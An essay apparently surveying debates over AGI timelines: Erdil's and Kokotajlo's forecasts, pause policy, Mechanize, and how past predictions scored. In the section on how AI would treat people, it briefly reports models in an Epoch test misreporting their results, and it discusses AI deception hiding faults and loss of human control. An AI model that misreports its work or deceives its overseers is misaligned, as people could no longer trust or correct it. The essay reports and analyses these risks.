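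Byrnes accepts that those last ten doublings can still make the difference between a useless system and a useful one. If a proof takes 20 correct steps in a row and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 10^20 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new way of thinking, but the label hardly matters to someone who wants to know when AI will prove theorems or do research. One commenter added that a general skill such as reasoning might take far less information to store than all the facts in a model's training text, so counting information may understate what reinforcement learning adds.

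According to Byrnes, language models should do best where they have plenty of human work to copy and a way to check answers automatically. Mathematics has both, so the year's successes there fit his view. He was writing before the autumn's biggest results and had mainly the unit distance problem in mind. He noted that mathematicians could follow that solution using concepts they already had, whereas a student needs years to absorb a new field. In 72 hours of training, AlphaZero had gone beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go, and he saw nothing comparable from language models.

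Benson-Tilsen has named results that would change his view. One is an AI that forms new scientific concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Another is a system that matches current models after training on a thousandth as much human data. The proofs of 2026 do not clearly meet the first test, because they answered questions that people had already posed. The leading models still learn from vast amounts of human text, so they do not meet the second.

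Byrnes finds it hard to turn his view into predictions about what language models will fail to do. He is confident that they will never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy, but that rules out little that could happen in the next ten years. His billion-dollar-company test is more practical, and the AI manager of the San Francisco shop was still far from passing it.

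## How the community responded and what longer timelines imply for action

In April 2025, Erdil complained that forecasts of AGI within one to ten years had become a "default position". He was objecting that this put the burden of proof on dissenters. If everyone starts by assuming early AGI, a dissenter has to rule out every route to it, while those who expect it don't have to say which trend leads there.

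One reply is that preparing for early AGI doesn't require thinking it likely. In *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk from Yudkowsky's institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They also said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Only the second statement conflicts with Erdil's forecast, since his median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years. Their case for a rapid policy response requires only the first statement and their claim that such AI would probably cause human extinction if built with today's methods.

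The reply justifies planning for early AGI without giving a reason to expect it, so it doesn't answer Erdil's complaint about forecasting. Planning around a small chance of early AGI can also make it seem more likely than it is, because people who spend their careers preparing for AGI in 2028 rarely hear the case for 2045.

Some readers thought even Erdil had conceded too much to the default. A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay found it odd that people wrote 10,000 words on AGI without asking whether AI had yet measurably automated any work, and had found little evidence that it had. One study of customer support, which ought to be easy to automate, found that language models helped new staff but made experienced staff less productive. The challenge was fair in early 2025, but it holds up poorly now, given the gains at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

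The default has also moved with the community's mood. Wiblin recalls that people were pessimistic in October 2025, when AI agents seemed too unreliable to use and GPT-5 had disappointed the public despite matching the existing trend. He prepared a video explaining why so many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion reversed just as he was finishing the research. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" that October, and two months later he compared their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

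A new model, Claude Opus 4.5, set off the change. Wiblin knows of no progress at the time on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles, and thinks that more data and computing had made each step in a long task more reliable. AI had been improving two to three times faster since September 2024 by Epoch's broad index of capabilities, so the pessimism about progress came while progress was fast. The assumption is a poor guide to which side should bear the burden of proof, because it can change within two months.

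### Preparing for an unlikely date

A simple example shows how the prudence argument works and what it depends on. Suppose a funder can pay for one of two programmes. Emergency work, such as better security at AI companies and plans for a sudden crisis, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if AGI arrives before 2030 and by 0.5 points if it arrives later. Slow research achieves nothing before 2030 but lowers the chance by 1 point after that. If *p* is the probability of AGI before 2030, the expected reductions are

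emergency work = 2p + 0.5(1 − p)

slow research = 1 − p

| Chance of AGI before 2030 | Emergency work | Slow research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.58 points | 0.95 points |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.50 |

With these invented figures, emergency work is the better choice whenever the chance of early AGI exceeds 20%. But the threshold depends on how much each programme can achieve. If slow research lowered the risk by 2 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 43%. Someone who says that even a small chance of early AGI justifies putting emergency work first is therefore also making a claim about how useful that work is.

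Another option is to wait, saving money now to spend later, as Hanson recommended in 2019. The money will still be available if AGI comes in 2060, but it will be no help if AGI comes before anyone spends it. His advice made sense for someone who thought AGI was probably at least a century away and would arrive through many small steps. It is much harder to defend if the chance of a sudden acceleration is 10% or 20%, as later dissenters have estimated.

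Ord's *Broad Timelines* favours spreading effort across the possible dates. In a simple model of how that might work, each doubling of the effort aimed at a period brings the same benefit if AGI arrives in that period, and the stakes are equal in every period. The best share of effort for each period then equals the probability that AGI arrives in it. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms, and with those probabilities more than a third of the effort would go to preparing for AGI arriving after January 2033, even though the forecast's most likely year was 2028.

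The model leaves out the option of waiting until the 2030s to begin work for the 2040s, which is a reason to spend more now on preparing for the early dates. But some work takes decades, and hiring more people later can't make up for a late start.

### Work that needs twenty years

Sharmake lists several kinds of work that longer timelines would make more worthwhile. Some are research programmes in which each step depends on the one before, so extra staff cannot speed them up much. One is infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe. Another is the study of natural abstractions, which asks whether very different minds will arrive at the same concepts. Sharmake also includes raising human intelligence, and says that questions such as whether the US economy will stay stable would matter far more than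 the community recognises.

Benson-Tilsen favours slow strategies of this sort. A project started in 2026 might take twenty years to help if, for example, it raised the intelligence of children who then had to grow up and become researchers. Benson-Tilsen forecasts roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2045, so the project would have about an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast at least a 10% chance that AI would not match top experts until after 2050, which would give the project a more than 10% chance of finishing in time.

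The project's expected value therefore differs by a factor of less than eight between the two forecasts. That is a large difference, but estimates of how much such a project would reduce the risk could easily differ by more. Slow projects are less attractive if timelines are short, but they still have some value and may deserve support if few other people are working on them.

Byrnes wants more work on the safety of brain-like AI, which is his own field. He expects AGI to use an algorithm that nobody has found yet, so studying today's language models may do little to make it safe. He also expects a sudden takeoff, which would leave researchers very little time if they waited for a working version. These reasons depend more on the kind of system he expects than on the date, so his advice would be much the same whether he expected the discovery in 2031 or 2049.

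Byrnes's view also complicates policy. He expects the discoverers to experiment with toy models on a few chips. Governments can hope to watch companies that need enormous data centres, but a halt to large training runs would not stop these small experiments, even if it worked well against the danger most of the community fears.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize. Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu that month and introduced Mechanize as "a company dedicated to automating all work". Until recently the two men had run Epoch AI, which produces data used by people on both sides of the timelines debate. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a listing for the interview, summarises their views: AGI in 2045 or later, no plausible intelligence explosion, and a belief that "the whole 'alignment' framing is wrong".

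The company's founders thought full automation was decades away and had set out to bring it about. Anyone who believes the world needs those decades to make AI safe has reason to object, and more reason the better the company does. The founders' long timeline is not a reply to this objection, because the forecast depends on what people do, and they were trying to change that.

The founders' defence has to come from their other views. Erdil expects AI to spread through the economy in stages and then to make the world much richer. If no sudden explosion is coming, people will have time to notice and correct problems, while delay would postpone the gains. In the interview, he and Besiroglu also discussed whether anyone can predictably influence the future. If nobody can, one company's restraint would achieve little, but the founders could not then be confident that their company would do much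 good either. The argument that people will have time to correct problems depends on an intelligence explosion being very unlikely, and Erdil now thinks one is more likely than he did then.

Epoch AI now lists Erdil and Barnett as former employees. It kept publishing Erdil after the launch, and his essay on multi-decade timelines appeared in its newsletter nine days after the interview. The essay gave his own view rather than an Epoch forecast, and in it he says that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines.

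By November 2026 Erdil had become a researcher at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, while Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and helped start a group that wants AI companies to stop. Long timelines may make it easier to work at an AI company with a clear conscience, but Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen show that long timelines do not necessarily lead people to such jobs.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

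Jane Street announced a panel for October 2026 in San Francisco. According to Patel, the panelists would be Kokotajlo, Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, with Ron Minsky as host. Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky at the firm in 2011, was not on the list. The panelists representing longer timelines would be forecasters who already accepted that AI could transform the economy within their lifetimes.

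Kokotajlo and Erdil then met on Patel's podcast in a discussion published on 27 November. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed much more than he had thought. He opened by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control, and AI systems with the wrong goals will be in charge within a couple of years. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027.

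According to Patel's summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. Erdil himself gave a software-only singularity perhaps a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thought the evidence was not strong enough to support a higher figure.

That is still a large change from April 2025, when Erdil gave about a 10% chance of a tenfold acceleration within a decade. Spread evenly, that is roughly 1% a year, whereas his newer estimate of 10 to 20% over three years is between 3 and 7% a year. The newer estimate is also for a more extreme event, which he illustrated in November as ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold acceleration. He remains a dissenter, but he has moved much closer to Kokotajlo on the question that divides them most.

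### Whether it is too early to pause

Kokotajlo's organisation wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) responds to an essay in which Dario Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. An immediate pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then try to negotiate a joint slowdown.

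Christiano also wants a pause, with a more specific condition for ending it. In his interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should halt progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies would then feel unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong.

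Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause. The line Patel chose as a subtitle for the November episode suggests why: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that the public sees as pointless may not last, and it may use up political support that would be more valuable later.

This argument depends heavily on the odds of an early explosion. Suppose governments will agree to only one pause, and that a pause is useless after an explosion. If the chance of an explosion before 2029 is *p*, waiting until then is worthwhile only if the later pause would be at least 1/(1 − p) times as useful as one now. At Erdil's 20%, it would need to be 1.25 times as useful. At Kokotajlo's odds, which are above 50%, it would need to be more than twice as useful. The two could therefore agree on how much public understanding would improve a pause and still disagree on when to have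 one.

Clear warning signs would favour waiting, because governments could delay action until the danger was near. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure an acceleration from inside a company, but the result surprised METR's own team.

Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, rejects the idea that people should be cautious about stopping AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI too late would be far worse than stopping AI too much. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about such a long halt to someone on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

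Grace's argument is strong against the fear of losing AI's benefits forever, but less effective against Erdil, whose concern seems to be that people will not yet see the need for a pause. If AI development is easy to restart, people may also restart it too soon. To answer him, Grace would need to show that an early pause makes a later one easier to obtain, or at least no harder.

People with fairly long timelines can still support restrictions. In July 2026, Wiblin gave four reasons why long timelines were still possible, including the unresolved gap between AI's performance on tidy tasks and on messy work. He then argued that it was time to limit dangerous research practices.

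### How AI would treat people

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about what happens once AI systems greatly outnumber people and can outthink them, and Erdil is the more hopeful of the two. They discussed whether such systems would be more like invaders, whom nobody wants in charge, or like descendants, since parents generally accept that their children will one day run the world. They also discussed whether the systems would care about people by default.

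Part of the dispute is about how to interpret today's models, which mostly seem nice. Their behaviour is some evidence that developers can train AI to be considerate. However, people can still correct or replace these models, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how an AI would act once nobody could. A longer timeline would help settle the question, because researchers could check over many generations of models whether good behaviour survives as capability grows. An intelligence explosion lasting a few months would leave little time for such tests.

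Participants also discussed the idea that misalignment could slow recursive self-improvement. A company cannot safely hand its research to AI systems that misreport their results, and in Epoch's test, both models that had not seen the answer misreported theirs. If the company notices the misreporting, it has to keep people involved, and progress stays slower. But this protection would fail once AI became good enough at research to be useful and good enough at deception to hide its faults.

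### The missing plan

Despite these differences, Kokotajlo and Erdil both wanted a plan that would make sense whichever of them was right, and they discussed why no such plan exists. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well is likely to require a global treaty. They also discussed people's denial about how good AI already is.

Kokotajlo's group has tried to offer a plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the government follows the group's recommendations. He told Lawfare that it was deliberately somewhat optimistic about the government's choices. He said that many ambitious ideas for handling AI turn out not to work when someone thinks through in detail what would happen next, and that writing a scenario forces the authors to do that. The main version relies on an international deal to slow AI development. If China seems determined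 to race whatever it is offered, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China by other means.

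## How the dissenters' forecasts have fared

Erdil's latest median forecast for full automation is 2040, which nobody will be able to check for a long time, but many smaller forecasts by dissenters and their opponents can already be checked.

### The forecasts and their milestones

The table converts waits such as "40 years" into calendar years. Single dates are medians unless marked otherwise.

| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
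|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 2012, 2019 | Human-level AI | At least a century away |
| Barnett | About 2021 | AI radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 |
| Barnett | By 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| Erdil | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | Several consecutive years of economic growth above 5% | About 2060 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Same | 2035 to 2040 |
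| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | Superintelligence | Probably 2030 to 2050 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Cotra | 2020 | AGI | 2050 |
| Cotra | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | Same | 2027 |
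| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% for 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's 2025 forecasts used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder.

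Forecasts for different milestones can be mistaken for a change of mind. Erdil's forecasts of 2060 and 2045, which appeared within about a month of each other, differ because one was about economic growth and the other about what AI can do, not because he had shortened his timeline. His latest date is also hard to compare with the others, because Patel reports it only as "full automation". If that includes physical jobs, Erdil's timeline for remote work has shortened by more than the table suggests.

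In the discussion of Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett wrote that his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition was 2047, later than the mid-2030s date he thought most likely, because he saw many possible delays, such as regulation and war. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics with a still larger gap between medians, which were 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition of AGI.

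### What can be scored before 2040

A median of 2040 leaves half the probability for later years, so nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it. The probabilities that forecasters gave to earlier dates come due sooner. In the conversation that Habryka and colleagues published in 2023, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. One way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to whatever then happened:

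| By the end of 2027 | Kokotajlo and Erdil | Cotra and Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has arrived | 8.3 to 1 for Kokotajlo | 3.3 to 1 for Cotra |
| AGI has not arrived | 1.9 to 1 for Erdil | 1.2 to 1 for Erdil |

Erdil's forecast scores slightly better than the other two if AGI doesn't arrive, but much worse if it does, because he put its probability closer to zero.

Forecasters who expect to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so they should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. Several revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that the first estimate was wrong, but they do not prove it.

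Suppose AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow, and a forecaster gives the fast case 20%. Each year brings one piece of news. If progress is really fast, the news points that way two thirds of the time, and if it is really slow, one third of the time. Each piece of "fast" news doubles the odds of the fast case, so three in a row raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, then 50%, then 67%. If 20% was the right place to start, the chance of three such revisions is

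0.2 × (2/3)³ + 0.8 × (1/3)³ ≈ 9%

If the right place to start was 80%, it is

0.8 × (2/3)³ + 0.2 × (1/3)³ ≈ 24%

The three revisions are 2.75 times as likely if the forecaster started far too low as if they were well calibrated. Someone who gave a 50% chance beforehand that the forecaster started far too low should now give it 73%. But about one in eleven well-calibrated forecasters would have the same record by bad luck.

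Erdil has twice shortened his forecast for roughly the same milestone, from 2063 to 2045 and then to 2040. In the example, a forecaster who started too low would be only about twice as likely to make two such revisions. Barnett, Patel and Christiano have also shortened their timelines, but they were reacting to much the same news, so their changes are not independent evidence of a shared bias.

The size of Erdil's change is more telling. If AGI had the same small chance of arriving every year, his median of 40 years in 2023 would still have been 40 years in 2026, which would have pushed his date later, to 2066. Instead, he moved it 23 years earlier. He has now removed most of the decades he added in 2023 in case the compute model was wrong.

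His smaller predictions had mixed results. He greatly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and he and Barnett wrongly expected widespread job losses before AI sped up AI research. But his preferred projection of Nvidia's revenue was almost exact for October 2026, and in December 2024 he correctly named programming and mathematics as early candidates for automation. So far he has been better at predicting which tasks AI would learn first than how quickly it would learn them.

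### The bet of 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu, who later founded Mechanize with Erdil, made their offer in April 2022. They were answering a LessWrong post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this greatly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven events and would win if no more than one of them happened before the deadline. Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had got wrong:

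| Event | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing already gives 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run uses over 10^30 operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Existing growth would reach this easily in another 3.5 years |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
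| AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

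Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%, but the odds meant he could still expect to profit. With a 40% chance of winning, for example, his side would gain an average of 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300. A taker had to be more than 75% sure that two of the events would happen by 2030. Readers pointed out that someone who believed the original post's 30% could reasonably turn this down. They also noted that winning money is little use to a person who expects a catastrophe before the payout. One proposed solution was for the doubter to pay at the start and get the money back with interest if the world survived. Both objections make the small number of takers weak evidence about what people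 believed.

Barnett's confidence fell within months. After AI models improved greatly on MATH, he downloaded the problems and found many of them surprisingly simple. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 deadline and 25% for the 2030 deadline, and in November 2022 he said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, although he didn't think he had technically lost yet. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline.

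Others besides Barnett misjudged these tests. *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts that its author had commissioned for MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. A year later, results were far above what the forecasters had thought likely. The author and other experts had also underestimated progress.

In the bet, two well-known dissenters clearly misjudged what AI could do on tests, but the result is much weaker evidence about when AI will change the economy. Barnett said at the time that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and having a large economic effect, and that he had chosen benchmarks so that people with different views of takeoff could accept the bet. About three years after the offer, AI had passed the academic tests but had not yet met the bet's conditions for a dishwashing robot and a self-driving car. This fits Erdil's expectation that physical skills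 would take longest.

### Benjamin Todd's scores

On 24 October 2026, Todd (2026) published a larger comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which checked forecasts against about 18 months of progress. He set out to score superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, the heads of AI companies and himself, and he also looked at forecasts by the general public and at *AI 2027*. He did not score Erdil, Hanson, Byrnes or the other dissenters, so their records have to be judged from their own predictions.

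| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
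| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd found that the people who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and that what they expected in six months generally took six to 18. Of his own five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of producing a certain kind of mathematical result by December 2027, and it produced one in September 2026.

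He gives two reasons for his errors. First, nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often picked a figure halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. Second, he misread low scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look nearly hopeless shortly before AI does well on it.

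Forecasts for a single year had been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with results at the end of 2025. Forecasters expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual). Underestimates grew larger in 2026.

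Erdil and Narayanan correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, but so did most other forecasters, including Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. This result therefore does not favour their view over his. Forecasts can distinguish the two sides only on questions where they disagree, such as how quickly the economy will change after AI can do most remote jobs.

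### Where short-timeline forecasts ran late

Hans Moravec, whose paradox Erdil uses, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had changed this to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. More recently, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks all three company leaders' predictions as wrong. The site picks the loudest predictions and had settled only five, so it does not give a general success rate. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss, whereas Todd's method counts it as slightly optimistic.

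In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
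|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified is 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China combines its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company can keep out cybercriminals and disloyal staff by mid-2026 | AI agents could still defeat security at Anthropic and OpenAI |
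| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best score had started at 72%, so AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast of public attention was even less accurate, since the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. They think AI has become more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had similarly mixed results. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical predictions held up, while those about politics, international relations and culture mostly did not.

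AI's contribution to AI research was also well behind the scenario in August, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. After METR's study of Anthropic that autumn, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. A part of the scenario can therefore go from late to early within a few months, especially when outsiders have to estimate what is happening inside a company.

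Progress at 75% of the scenario's predicted pace is still much closer to Kokotajlo's forecasts than to Erdil's. According to the update, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued. But the scenario's largest claims concern dates that have not yet arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises one of them as the automation of most of the economy by about 2029. That outcome would contradict Erdil's forecast most directly, and accurate predictions about revenue and coding in 2026 are only weak evidence for it.

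### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Most of the change came from correcting how the model treated AI's help with research before full automation, and less came from new evidence. Lifland's personal median moved by only about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032, because he had distrusted the old model and already added time to its estimate.

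Other forecasters moved the same way. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. He thinks people had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make AI better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, and lost confidence when it did not. They also realised that much of the recent improvement had come from letting models think for longer, and that developers could not keep increasing thinking time so quickly without many more chips.

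The project's forecasts reversed direction in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. The performance of Claude Opus 4.6 also persuaded Kokotajlo that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, instead of the three he had previously assumed. On a simple extrapolation, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, since it removes 1.6 doublings of four months each.

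By August the project had a method that depended less on guessing a time horizon. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would arrive in spring 2030. Errors in the estimate of today's speedup therefore change the date fairly little, but the date depends heavily on the assumption that the doubling time will not lengthen.

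These revisions went in both directions, so they don't suggest a persistent bias the way Erdil's do. But the project's dates can shift by more than a year after a few months of evidence or a change in a model. They may also become harder to score because, according to the August update, the forecasts now assume that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI development and the Automated Coder arrives in 2032, the project could say that its forecast did not cover that case. Erdil's dates don't come with this condition, so a political slowdown could make his forecast look better for reasons unrelated to his arguments.

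### Tests for 2027

Erdil made two short-range predictions on Patel's podcast in November 2026. By 2027 he expects:

- AI that can beat any video game on Steam
- AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed

Both are predictions of rapid progress, so if AI fails either test, Erdil will have overestimated near-term gains despite his long overall timeline. If it passes both, his median of 2040 could still be right, though a capable laundry robot would weaken the part of Moravec's paradox that concerns physical work.

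Kokotajlo's forecast that AI research will become fully automated in 2027 is a more direct test of his disagreement with Erdil, although he allows that it may take until 2028 or 2029. Their probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 can also be scored. If Kokotajlo's is 50%, the bottom of his range, and Erdil's is 20%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Neither result would prove that one of them had the better method.

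The laundry prediction will need exact terms, like those of the 2022 bet, before anyone can score it. That bet required a dishwashing robot to make errors in fewer than 1% of full tests, take less than 120% of the average human time and start from natural arrangements of dishes. A video counted only if it came with the malfunction rate and enough information to work out the robot's speed. Erdil's Steam prediction needs similar rules about how many attempts the AI gets and whether developers may train it on the game beforehand.
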